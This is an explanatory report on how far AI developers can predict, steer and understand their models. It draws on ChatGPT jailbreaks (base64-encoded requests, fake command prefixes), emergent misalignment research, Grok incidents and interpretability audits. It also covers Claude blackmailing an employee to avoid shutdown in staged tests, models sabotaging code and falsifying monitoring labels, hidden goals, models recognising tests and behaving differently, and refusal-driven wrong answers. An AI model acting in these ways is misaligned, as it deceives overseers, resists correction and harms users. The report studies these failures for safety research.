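# Whether leading AI developers can control their own models, and what public launch means for safety testing

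## What does it mean for a developer to control its model, and why did ChatGPT raise the question?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and offer them to the public through chatbots, coding tools and other products. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best known of these products, had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. A developer controls its model to the extent that it can predict what the model will do, steer it toward intended behavior, and detect and stop unintended behavior.

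People began publicly asking how much control developers have over their models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within days, users found prompts that made the chatbot do things OpenAI had trained it to refuse. That December, the essayist Scott Alexander concluded that the leading AI companies could not control their models, and guessed that OpenAI had released ChatGPT so that the public would find its faults. Judging either claim requires some understanding of where a model's behaviour comes from.

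### How developers make and govern a model

A programmer can make ordinary software refuse a request by writing a rule, and a colleague can later find the line of code that contains it. Language models have no such line because they are built with deep learning. In this method, a network learns its tasks from data instead of from hand-written instructions, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The model's later behaviour results from all those weights together.

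The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the network learns to predict what comes next. OpenAI gives the example of completing the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has picked up grammar, facts, some ability to reason and many of the biases in its text. It can continue almost any passage, but pretraining isn't designed to make it helpful or teach it to refuse requests.

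That comes mainly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training that rewards answers people rate well and penalises those they rate badly. OpenAI (2022) described the steps for ChatGPT in its launch post. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as the trainers would, and trained ChatGPT over several rounds to produce answers that score highly.

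OpenAI's reviewers could rate only a tiny share of the conversations that users would later have. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that it could not predict every input. Instead of writing detailed instructions for each one, it gave reviewers guidelines and relied on the model to generalise from their ratings. It compared the process to training a dog. One result was the stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Jan Leike, then head of the company's alignment team, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that nobody had explicitly put the phrase in. Reviewers had rated answers containing it highly, and the model kept using it.

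Developers also give a finished model written instructions at run time, usually in a system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's message. A developer can write this text in plain English and change it within minutes, which makes it look more like programming, but the model processes it as further input, and its response depends on everything it learned before. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its model Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and produced a run of antisemitic remarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligent AI, cites the case in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* to argue that developers can only patch such faults by trial and error. Musk himself adjusted the system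 prompt without success and complained that the problem was in the underlying model.

Many developers use safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts or answers and block the dangerous ones. ChatGPT launched with such a filter, and OpenAI expected it to let some bad material through and block some harmless material. A classifier does not change the main model's tendencies. Like the main model, it has learned from examples, so it can misjudge a case unlike those it has seen.

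After release, developers monitor how people use the model and what they complain about. Monitoring only supplies information, so to fix a problem developers must retrain the model, change the software around it or, if necessary, withdraw it. Withdrawal is the most dependable measure, because taking a model off a company's own servers is ordinary engineering. However, it removes the model's good behaviour along with the bad, and it doesn't work if the public has already downloaded the model's weights. Since any of these measures can fail, developers combine them, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

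### Four abilities that make up control

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that control in engineering usually means managing a system's behaviour to reach a desired outcome despite disturbances, often through a feedback loop. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control of an AI system as the ability to oversee it and to adjust or stop its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

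Together, these definitions cover steering a model, noticing its failures and stopping it, but they mostly leave out predicting what it will do. Prediction matters a great deal in deciding whether to release a model, because the developer has to decide before it has seen most of the situations in which people will use the model. A company that predicts poorly can still notice and repair failures, but only after they have affected someone.

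OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a developer failed to predict its models' behaviour. The company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality for users who chose it, without knowing that the reward for that style favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the uses of "goblin", and the habit also spread to conversations where users had not chosen that setting.

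The same episode shows how developers steer a model in everyday practice. OpenAI had already started training a later model, GPT-5.5, by the time it traced the cause, and employees who tried the new model in the coding tool Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress them in Codex, a stopgap that left the underlying tendency in the model. For future training, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data.

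A developer can have the right information about its model and still misread it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that measurements before launch had generally looked good, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear.

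OpenAI was quicker to stop the fault. Late that Sunday it changed the system prompt to soften the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the company had failed to predict a fault, caught it late, and removed it with little difficulty. Describing the company only as "in control" or "not in control" would leave out most of that.

The rollback was easy partly because a tested older version was available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats control as a property of the wider system of people, institutions and machines. On that view, to intervene, someone must be able to detect a dangerous process, find its source and interrupt it while essential functions continue. The more a hospital or power company depends on a model, the more disruptive it is to switch the model off, even when the switch works perfectly.

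Users exposed a failure of steering, not a "loss of control" in the strongest sense. Bengio and colleagues reserve that phrase for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. ChatGPT in 2022 was far from that condition, since OpenAI could have shut it down at any time.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

A model can cause harm through misuse or misbehaviour. In misuse, a person gets the model to do harm, for instance by disguising a request for instructions on stealing a car. In misbehaviour, the model does something that neither the user nor the developer wanted. Examples include ChatGPT inventing an answer to a factual question asked in good faith and GPT-4o flattering its users.

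Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) further divides misbehaviour into misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment is when a system "knowingly" causes harm against its developers' intent, and a mistake is when the harm depends on circumstances the system could not have known. The paper's example of a mistake is telling a joke about death, which would usually be funny, to a user who happens to be at a funeral. It uses "knowingly" loosely, to cover any cause present in the system or its training. By that standard, ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 looks like misalignment, because OpenAI traced its likely cause to the reward signals used in training.

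The remedies also differ. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons doesn't help a person who gets bad advice in a friendly tone. However, an adversarial prompt (also called a jailbreak) is evidence about how well a developer can steer its model, even when the prompt's author is only curious. Such a prompt is written to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Most of the people who attacked ChatGPT in its first week seem to have been only curious.

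### The launch of ChatGPT

Kevin Roose of The New York Times, in a column that Picciano (2023) reprinted under the title *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reported that in mid-November 2022 OpenAI executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. ChatGPT appeared thirteen days later. The company had been preparing a stronger model, GPT-4, for early 2023. According to Roose's unnamed sources, some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they thought that releasing one built on an older model would bring in feedback to improve the new one.

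Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Some employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quoted. It reached one million users within five days.

OpenAI had tested the chatbot, but the team told Heaven that it had prepared this release like earlier ones, because the underlying GPT-3.5 models were already available to software developers and seemed safe enough. Staff and outside groups did some red-teaming, deliberately trying to make the model fail before others did, and trusted users had early access. GPT-3.5 also produced the unwanted outputs they found.

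The public began bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards at once. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, dates its entry *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease* to launch day and lists eleven reports under it, from a researcher's tweet to articles in The Washington Post and The Times. Steven Piantadosi, who heads a computation and language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, got the chatbot to write code that classed only White or Asian men as good scientists. *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022), a Bloomberg article, reported that another user obtained song lyrics saying a woman in a lab coat was probably there to clean the floor. Other users got past the filters by changing the form of a forbidden request. ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the user encoded the question in base64, a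 standard way of writing data as plain characters, and would write stories about Hitler if the prompt began with what looked like a computer command.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that users give such answers a "thumbs down" to help the system improve. Piantadosi told Alba it was disappointing that the company left the repair to its users, and said the problem needed a serious look at the architecture, training data and goals.

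### Alexander's essay

Alexander collected several of these prompts in an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The content worried him less than OpenAI's failure to prevent it despite trying hard. The company plainly did not want a chatbot that journalists could trick into praising racism, but the best technique it knew had failed in public. Alexander wrote that perhaps it is bad that "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs". The people who worked on the problem had admitted to him that they had no better technique.

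Alexander's first complaint about RLHF was that it works poorly. Training on examples does generalise, so a model penalised for a racist answer also becomes less likely to give a sexist one. But the returns diminish, as an earlier experiment by the AI safety group Redwood Research had suggested to him, and the failures may never reach zero. The failures were also unlike human ones, since no person gives up a secret just because someone asks in baby talk. ChatGPT could explain eloquently why an answer was wrong and then give it anyway. Alexander raised this against the old reassurance that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what its makers meant. He allowed, based on rumours, that more intelligent models might do somewhat better.

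Alexander next argues that penalising a model for one fault during RLHF may push it into another. He supposed that OpenAI's raters were rewarding answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims conflict. When ChatGPT did not know an answer, it made one up, which sounded helpful but was false. When asked about the average heights of men and women, it avoided a true answer that might have given offence. Alexander did not know the raters' actual instructions, but statements from OpenAI support his main point. Leike gave Heaven nearly the same list of aims (helpful, truthful, nontoxic), and OpenAI had conceded at launch that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

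The last complaint concerns models that did not yet exist. A sufficiently capable model that disliked being penalised could behave well while its trainers watched and misbehave later. Alexander considered ChatGPT far too simple to do this, so in 2022 the argument rested on reasoning alone. Anyone with an internet connection could reproduce the evidence for the other two complaints.

Alexander wrote that OpenAI had "probably" released the chatbot to use the public "as free labor to find adversarial examples", and that people had found thousands. This was his inference, and he cited no source inside the company. OpenAI gave broader reasons at launch. It said it wanted to learn about ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses and to get feedback on problems it did not already know about. It was particularly interested in harmful answers that might arise in ordinary, non-adversarial use. It also offered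 prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful feedback, and described the release as a step in its "iterative deployment", its term for releasing successive systems, learning from their use and adjusting the next.

Later interviews support part of the guess. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the company added the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data, and Leike said of each better model that "we want to put it out and test it". But both also said OpenAI knew before the release that jailbreaks were possible, so finding them is less likely to have been the main purpose. The guess also leaves out the fear of rivals that Roose's sources described. OpenAI certainly used public failures as training material, but the evidence does not settle whether it launched ChatGPT to get them.

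Alexander expected the method to succeed up to a point. He thought OpenAI might, within months or years, bring its chatbot to the usual standard of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives can break it" and everyone else uses it as intended. He added that learning from failures would stop working once a single failure could be disastrous, or once a model behaved differently when unobserved. His forecast covers people who set out to break a model, but not users who ask an honest question and get a fabricated answer. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's cofounders, called fabrication the team's biggest concern before the launch.

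## How far can a developer steer what its model does?

Researchers can test how well steering works by training a model for or against a behaviour and then measuring how often it occurs. They have done this many times since 2022. Accidents at AI companies also provide evidence, but it is harder to interpret, because a company that tolerates a behaviour can look much like one that tried and failed to prevent it.

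### Redwood's injury filter

Alexander's doubts about RLHF drew on an experiment by Redwood Research. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which used a task that almost anyone could judge. The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences. A much smaller model, the classifier, estimated the chance that each one introduced an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a very low threshold.

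Contractors then tried to fool the classifier by writing descriptions of injuries that it would rate as safe. Redwood added the successful ones to the training data, retrained the classifier, and had the contractors try again. In the last round, they had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. People wrote about 6,400 of the training examples, and GPT-3 produced another 12,500 by paraphrasing some of them.

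After the adversarial training, a contractor needed an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. On ordinary text, however, the training made no measurable difference. In a fresh sample containing 2,447 injuries, the classifier missed two before the training and two or three afterwards. It missed so few largely because of the strict threshold, which also made it reject about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

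Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten reported that Redwood had to punish six thousand incorrect responses to halve the rate of incorrect responses per unit of time. That is a fair description of the attacks, since doubling the time per successful attack halves the number of successes per hour. But Alexander later described this as a halving of the "failure rate" in general, which the data do not support. He also called the method RLHF, but Redwood trained a filter to catch injuries in the stories and never trained the story-writing model to avoid them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about safeguard classifiers than about the training that shaped ChatGPT.

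Redwood Research was more pessimistic than Alexander. Its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* admits that the first announcement was too positive and that the classifier still made flagrant mistakes. One researcher took about 40 minutes to construct a passage containing the words "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would give little protection against other attacks. It did not conclude that adversarial training fails in general, because its models were small and it had made avoidable mistakes, such as retraining too rarely.

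### Narrow training, broad effects

Unlike Redwood, which got less change than it wanted, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) got far more than they had trained for. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes this effect, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. It contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it.

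After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. One answer said that AI should enslave humans, and another suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

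Training on secure code did not produce this effect. Training on the same insecure code did not produce it on the same questions either, when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a lesson on security. Since the code was the same, the researchers suspected that the apparent intent behind it made the difference. Supplying flawed code for a lesson is helpful, but slipping it to an unsuspecting user is sabotage.

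In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, some of which people can interpret, and compared the model's features before and after training on bad advice. They named one feature that had become stronger the "toxic persona". Turning up this feature alone made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in a misaligned version made those answers rarer.

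On this account, pretraining leaves a model able to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, and training it on examples of quiet sabotage strengthens its tendency to imitate villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated those features and repeatedly found stories about villainous characters and domination. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning. A reward is only a score, so the model had no malicious text to copy, which suggests that it could already imitate a malicious character.

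Researchers dispute how widely the effect occurs. Betley and colleagues had chosen their eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In five of seven affected training runs, they could avoid the effect by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task. Betley and colleagues, working with a smaller model, had expected early stopping not to help.

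Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The explanation is still unsettled. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing accounts are based on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

These doubts should reassure a frontier developer only a little, because its models are among the largest, where Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect most reliably, and it cannot read everything it trains on. The original result was also hard to predict. Betley and colleagues knew exactly what was in their dataset, and the outcome still surprised them and others in the field.

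### Grok in July 2025 and January 2026

xAI had a similar surprise with Grok, but the cause was a few lines of instructions. As Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the company had added its instruction about politically incorrect claims over the 4 July weekend in 2025. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it released another update. By the next morning xAI was investigating Grok's posts on X, Musk's social network, where the chatbot was producing antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any provocation.

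xAI's explanation, which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that the second update had unexpectedly brought back some outdated instructions. The company tested the instructions piece by piece to find the harmful ones. They told Grok to understand and reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Few people would read these lines as permission to praise Hitler. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in a thread.

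The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, and repairing the chatbot took longer. On 15 July, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), xAI reported two further problems with its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said in order to agree with them. xAI changed the instructions again. Eventually, according to MIRI, it had to forbid Grok from searching, on contentious subjects, for earlier statements by Musk, the company or the chatbot itself.

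xAI apologised and took the chatbot offline, so it clearly had not wanted this behaviour, just as OpenAI had not wanted ChatGPT to flatter its users that April. The case for a failure of steering is much weaker in the second incident. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Users quickly discovered that Grok would also sexualise photographs of real women and children.

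The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images sorted with an AI tool. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the nonprofit could not separate altered photographs of real people from invented pictures.

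The first restriction, on 8 or 9 January, only limited image editing to paying users. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) presents both incidents as evidence that developers lack reliable ways to control their models. It questions whether developers will be able to control systems smarter than humans if Musk cannot stop Grok from undressing users even after a backlash. But xAI's unwillingness to act better explains why Grok kept doing this in the first two weeks of January. In July, xAI had taken Grok offline within a day. In January, it left the feature running for about a week after the French government was already objecting on the 2nd, then limited it to paying users. Refusing such requests was technically possible, since ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot declined similar ones in a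 Reuters test described in Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026).

Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out that xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited the sexualisation of children, so some of the images did conflict with the company's stated wishes. But xAI left that rule unenforced, so it had not yet tried very hard to steer its model.

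The failures that remained after the restrictions are harder to interpret. By early February Grok's public account had stopped producing images on the same scale. Yet Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok still sometimes complied when nine reporters tested it, even when they warned that the people shown did not consent. A reporter for The Verge found that Grok readily undressed men, for free and on the website without an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. An outsider cannot tell whether xAI was unable to make the restriction hold or drew it too narrowly.

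### Teaching Claude why

The best evidence that steering is improving comes from Anthropic, which had a serious failure of its own to fix. In 2025 its researchers tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email, which reveals that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

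Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the problem mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the test it acted alone with tools such as email. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it as science fiction often does. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

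The researchers first tried to fix the problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the test. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, but training on these helped only a little. They got much better results by generating new answers under an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly within established rules, and removing the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the second it was more likely to reason about its ethics and values.

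The most efficient dataset contained no scenarios of this kind. In it, users describe dilemmas of their own, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude advises them. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over three staged tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

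| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, selected for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the largest set of test-like cases with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases had lowered the test scores without a matching improvement on the audit. Anthropic's commercial models show a similar pattern, although they also differ in other ways. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero.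 But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

A plausible explanation is that a model can learn a very narrow lesson from examples of good conduct alone. It can fit thousands of transcripts in which an assistant declines to sabotage a rival by learning to decline in similar scenes. Reasons about honesty, oversight and harm to other people apply to many more scenes. The quality of the reasons also mattered. In making the advice data, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to follow Anthropic's principles more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, even though the conversations covered the same kinds of dilemma.

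Those principles come from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of the values and character it wants the model to have. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Results on the staged tests also improved when the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations, even though the model never needed the tools.

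This looks like emergent misalignment in reverse. In both cases, training on a limited set of examples seems to shift the model's general character, even in tasks the examples didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues expected a similar effect from the constitution, and hoped that training on some of Claude's traits would bring out the rest. They say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

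Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were no longer Anthropic's newest models by May 2026. These models had the advantage of finishing pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. Anthropic has used the methods on every commercial model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but it has no systematic evidence of how the methods will work on more capable models.

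### Average behaviour and unfamiliar situations

The problem appears to be solved on the blackmail test itself. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of a general improvement, because Anthropic had trained it on cases like the test. The later scores are stronger evidence, although those models may have seen descriptions of the test during pretraining.

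A good average result can also hide a fault that appears only with certain inputs. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 benign examples were enough to suppress emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then passed the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

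The researchers got the same result when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, a common way of writing text in code. They also mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes. The model trained on these gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

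These experiments were small and artificial, and the remedies reduced misbehaviour even when the cues were present. But commercial training data also mixes good examples with some bad ones, and a developer that does not know about the bad ones has little idea which cues to test.

Kutasov and colleagues tested for a much broader change in character, and their results carried over to situations unlike the training. That is progress since 2022, when Redwood's training gave little protection beyond the attacks it had used, but it is still far from a guarantee. A later post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team still thought that alignment training often generalises poorly.

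Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (earn a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task) if its training encouraged that. Their audits also cannot rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. A developer can now bring the rate of misbehaviour close to zero in the situations it tests, but it has no measured rate for situations it has not thought to include.

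## How far do developers understand why their models act as they do?

A developer can't test every situation, but it could still be confident in its model if it understood how the model works inside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that no developer does. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it chooses one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour.

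### Why the numbers are not an explanation

A company that runs a model can read every weight and record every activation, the number that each simulated neuron produces while the model processes a text. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* observes that this makes it seem possible to reverse-engineer the network. However, the numbers are unlabelled, and nothing in training requires any part of the network to match an idea a person would recognise.

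Researchers at first hoped that each neuron would represent one concept. Some neurons in image-recognition networks did. One detected cars, partly by responding to wheel-detecting neurons in an earlier layer. In language models, however, most neurons responded to many unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. An observer therefore learns very little from knowing that a particular neuron is active.

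### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) works through a small example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It would give the same answer whether it had memorised it from a similar sentence in its training text or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

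The first step is to find features, the patterns of activity that stand for concepts. The activations in one layer form a list of numbers, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each list of activations as a sum of a few of those directions. Researchers then label a feature by reading passages that activate it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

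For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, also with 30 million features. It builds an approximate copy of Claude, called a replacement model, in which features take the place of most neurons. They found groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for capitals, and others that pushed the model towards naming a capital or towards the word "Austin".

The second step is to trace how these features combine. The researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed those with little influence, and grouped the rest by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, showed the Dallas features activating the Texas features, which combined with the capital features to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route to the answer.

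The graph describes the replacement model, so the third step is to change features in Claude itself and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

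This last result is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step. However, only about a quarter of the prompts they tried gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they recovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning.

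### Explaining real failures

The same methods have explained some failures that users meet, including fabrication. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found a circuit that by default makes the model decline to answer for lack of information. When the model recognises a well-known name, a "known entity" feature switches that circuit off. The feature can also respond to a name that the model recognises but has no other information about, and the model then invents an answer. The researchers caused this failure deliberately by changing the relevant features, which made Claude assert that an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays chess.

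Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a failure caused by caution. They gave the same model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall largely to one feature associated with refusal, which kept parts of the network from attending to the correct answer. Turning down that feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

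In both cases the researchers already knew about the fault and looked for its cause. A safety audit is harder because the auditor has to find out what is wrong, if anything.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested whether its methods could uncover a model's hidden goal. A "red team" trained a version of Claude to appease the biases of the reward models used in RLHF, and several "blue teams" tried to discover this goal. The model was reluctant to reveal it when asked directly. Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some used interpretability tools productively. Anthropic's researchers also found features inside the model that represented the goal.

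The experiment had a known right answer, so nobody could mistake a plausible but wrong explanation for a discovery. But Amodei credits interpretability in only some of the successes, so it is unclear whether any team needed it. The blue teams also knew there was a fault to find. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, though a model that hid its intentions would presumably be harder to catch.

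### Audits before release

Anthropic has since used these tools on models it was about to sell. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that represented this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The misbehaviour rate then rose to about 8%.

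The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, so the true rate could be higher. Changing a model's activity can also have side effects, which an auditor has to rule out before attributing the altered model's behavior to the original. Even so, the audit showed that the perfect score was misleading, and Anthropic did not need a detailed account of how the model works to discover this.

For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how it works. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The pair is trained to rebuild the activations accurately, so the description has to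 carry information about them. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

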